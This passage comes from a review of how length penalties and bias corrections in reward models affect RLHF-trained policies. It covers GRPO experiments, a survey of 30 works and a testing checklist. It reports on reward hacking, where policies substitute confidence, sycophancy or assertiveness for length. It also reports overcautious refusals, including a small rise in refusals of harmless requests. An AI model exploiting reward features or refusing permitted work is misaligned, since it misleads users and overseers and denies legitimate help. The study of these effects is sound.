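The strongest penalty also went well beyond correcting a bias. GRPO without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit may have restrained their growth. With λ at 4, responses were about as long as the starting model's, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were small and uncertain. The damage was clear with λ at 8, which made responses 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Even so, the accuracy interval there is wide, from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, sampling error accounts for only about 3 points in either direction, so the four runs must have differed a lot.

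The experiment tested a fixed length penalty on one policy, one reward model and one training dataset. It did not test a reward model with separate quality and length heads, such as ODIN. ODIN might do less damage because it removes the reward for length, whereas a large penalty rewards brevity. The example with the hedged answer shows that removing the reward can be enough to cause substitution, but whether this happens with ODIN is untested.

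### Related training results

Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 test of a fixed length penalty with PPO, in which the policy's win rate still declined late in training. The researchers attributed the decline to overcautious refusals, which the penalty did not target. But they did not measure whether the penalized policy refused more often than an unpenalized one, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

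In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a coauthor report a more reassuring result. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics, with a penalty on the length of the reasoning that precedes the answer. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing they considered too concerning. On a test that gives the model a hint, its written reasoning became a more faithful account of how it reached the answer. The experiment is only a partial check on substitution because a program can verify many mathematics answers, which leaves a policy less to gain from sounding confident.

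*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a length correction that caused the opposite bias during training. The reward came from a frozen critic, a network that scores each attempt at a mathematics problem. Without a correction, the critic favored short responses. Training with four strengths of correction, from none to full, changed response length by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The full correction made the policy exploit length almost as much as no correction did, but in the other direction. This shows why a correction needs testing in training, although it isn't substitution, because the exploited feature was still length. The two intermediate strengths changed length much less, which supports trying partial corrections.

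Correcting several biases together leaves a policy fewer features to exploit. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers length, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, and sycophancy. Its tests include the hard split of RM-Bench and pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, even though the longer one had at least as much Markdown. These tests use fixed responses, so good scores can't rule out that a trained policy would exploit a different bias instead. Some biases may also be hard to remove, since Fein and colleagues class some of the failures they found as resistant to linear correction.

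### The survey of 30 published works

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to certify success:

- **Five** contain a setting where policy quality fell. These involve length balancing (in two works), R-DPO, post-hoc calibration and the projection method, with the last two failures coming from the best-of-64 retest.
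- **Twelve** report better policies but don't measure a stated list of other spurious features.
- **Thirteen** don't isolate the correction's effect on policy quality, or don't measure it.

ODIN is in the second group. Its policies scored higher than ordinary ones at equal length, but Chen and colleagues used only one starting model and did not measure changes in confidence, sycophancy or other untargeted features. Their evidence is therefore compatible with success, success with a side effect, or a harmful swap of one bias for another that the judge did not detect. The later retests of ODIN did not measure those features either, so they don't settle this.

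RRM, FiMi-RM, Rc-BT and CROME are in the same group. CROME's results include one small sign of a side effect. In best-of-N selection, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected reward model at every N tested. None of the 30 works measured a trained policy's confidence, though a length correction could easily affect it.

A work can be in the first group even if its main proposal didn't fail. Bu and colleagues' work is there because of length balancing, which they used as a baseline. Their own method, ALBM, is in the second group.

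The placement of R-DPO is also debatable. On the TL;DR summaries with β at 0.05, the length penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues considered the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Their definitions require comparing policies at the same β, but a developer who can choose β would care more about Park and colleagues' comparison at equal length, which favored R-DPO.

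### Is the standard too demanding?

Full success is hard to achieve because it requires that no other spurious feature changes, and length is tied to many features. Shorter responses will usually contain fewer headings and exclamation marks even if the policy's style is the same. Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within a margin of sampling error, but they count a side effect if any one feature exceeds its margin, without adjusting for the number of features tested. With ten independent features and 95% margins, a correction that changed none of them would still have a 40% chance of appearing to have a side effect. They chose this rule because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real shift.

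A correction isn't necessarily harmful just because it can't be shown to have succeeded. Better policies at equal length, as with ODIN, are good evidence that a correction was useful, and a developer may reasonably accept a side effect if responses improve overall. But the judge may share the bias that replaced the one removed. Lamparth and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A policy that writes more assertively could therefore win comparisons at equal length while making more mistakes.

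In many cases, the missing measurements would have taken little extra compute. Chen and colleagues had already trained dozens of policies, and could have tested their factual accuracy and stated confidence without further training. Best-of-N takes even less compute, though it's a rougher guide to what PPO or GRPO would produce. It therefore seems reasonable to expect papers on new methods to report measurements of a few untargeted features, even if full certification isn't yet possible.

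### A checklist for testing a new method

A developer can test a new method with the following steps, most of which come from Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations:

1. **List the features to track.** Include length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum, and preferably formatting, hedging and refusals. Write the list before seeing any results.
2. **Measure the bias within prompts.** Report the correlation or slope among responses to the same prompt, not only a pooled figure.
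3. **Train matched policies.** Use the original reward for one and the corrected reward for the other, with the same starting model, the same β and several random seeds. If this costs too much, use best-of-N.
4. **Compare the two policies directly.** Do this at equal length as well as at equal β, and don't rely on comparisons with the SFT model alone.
5. **Measure quality independently of the reward.** Include questions that the policy must answer in its own words, since multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal the damage in the GRPO experiment.
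6. **Report every listed feature for both policies.** Give uncertainty intervals, and count features such as headings per 100 words so that a change in length doesn't look like a change in style.
7. **Report the spread of scores before and after the correction.** If it changed, repeat the comparison with the corrected scores rescaled to the original spread.
8. **Try partial corrections.** Remove a quarter, half and three quarters of the estimated bias, as well as all of it.
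9. **Repeat the test under different conditions.** Use a starting model from another family, and estimate the bias from a second set of responses, such as one with human labels if the first had AI labels.
10. **Limit the claim to what the test covered.** If no tracked feature changed, report that there was no substitution among those features.
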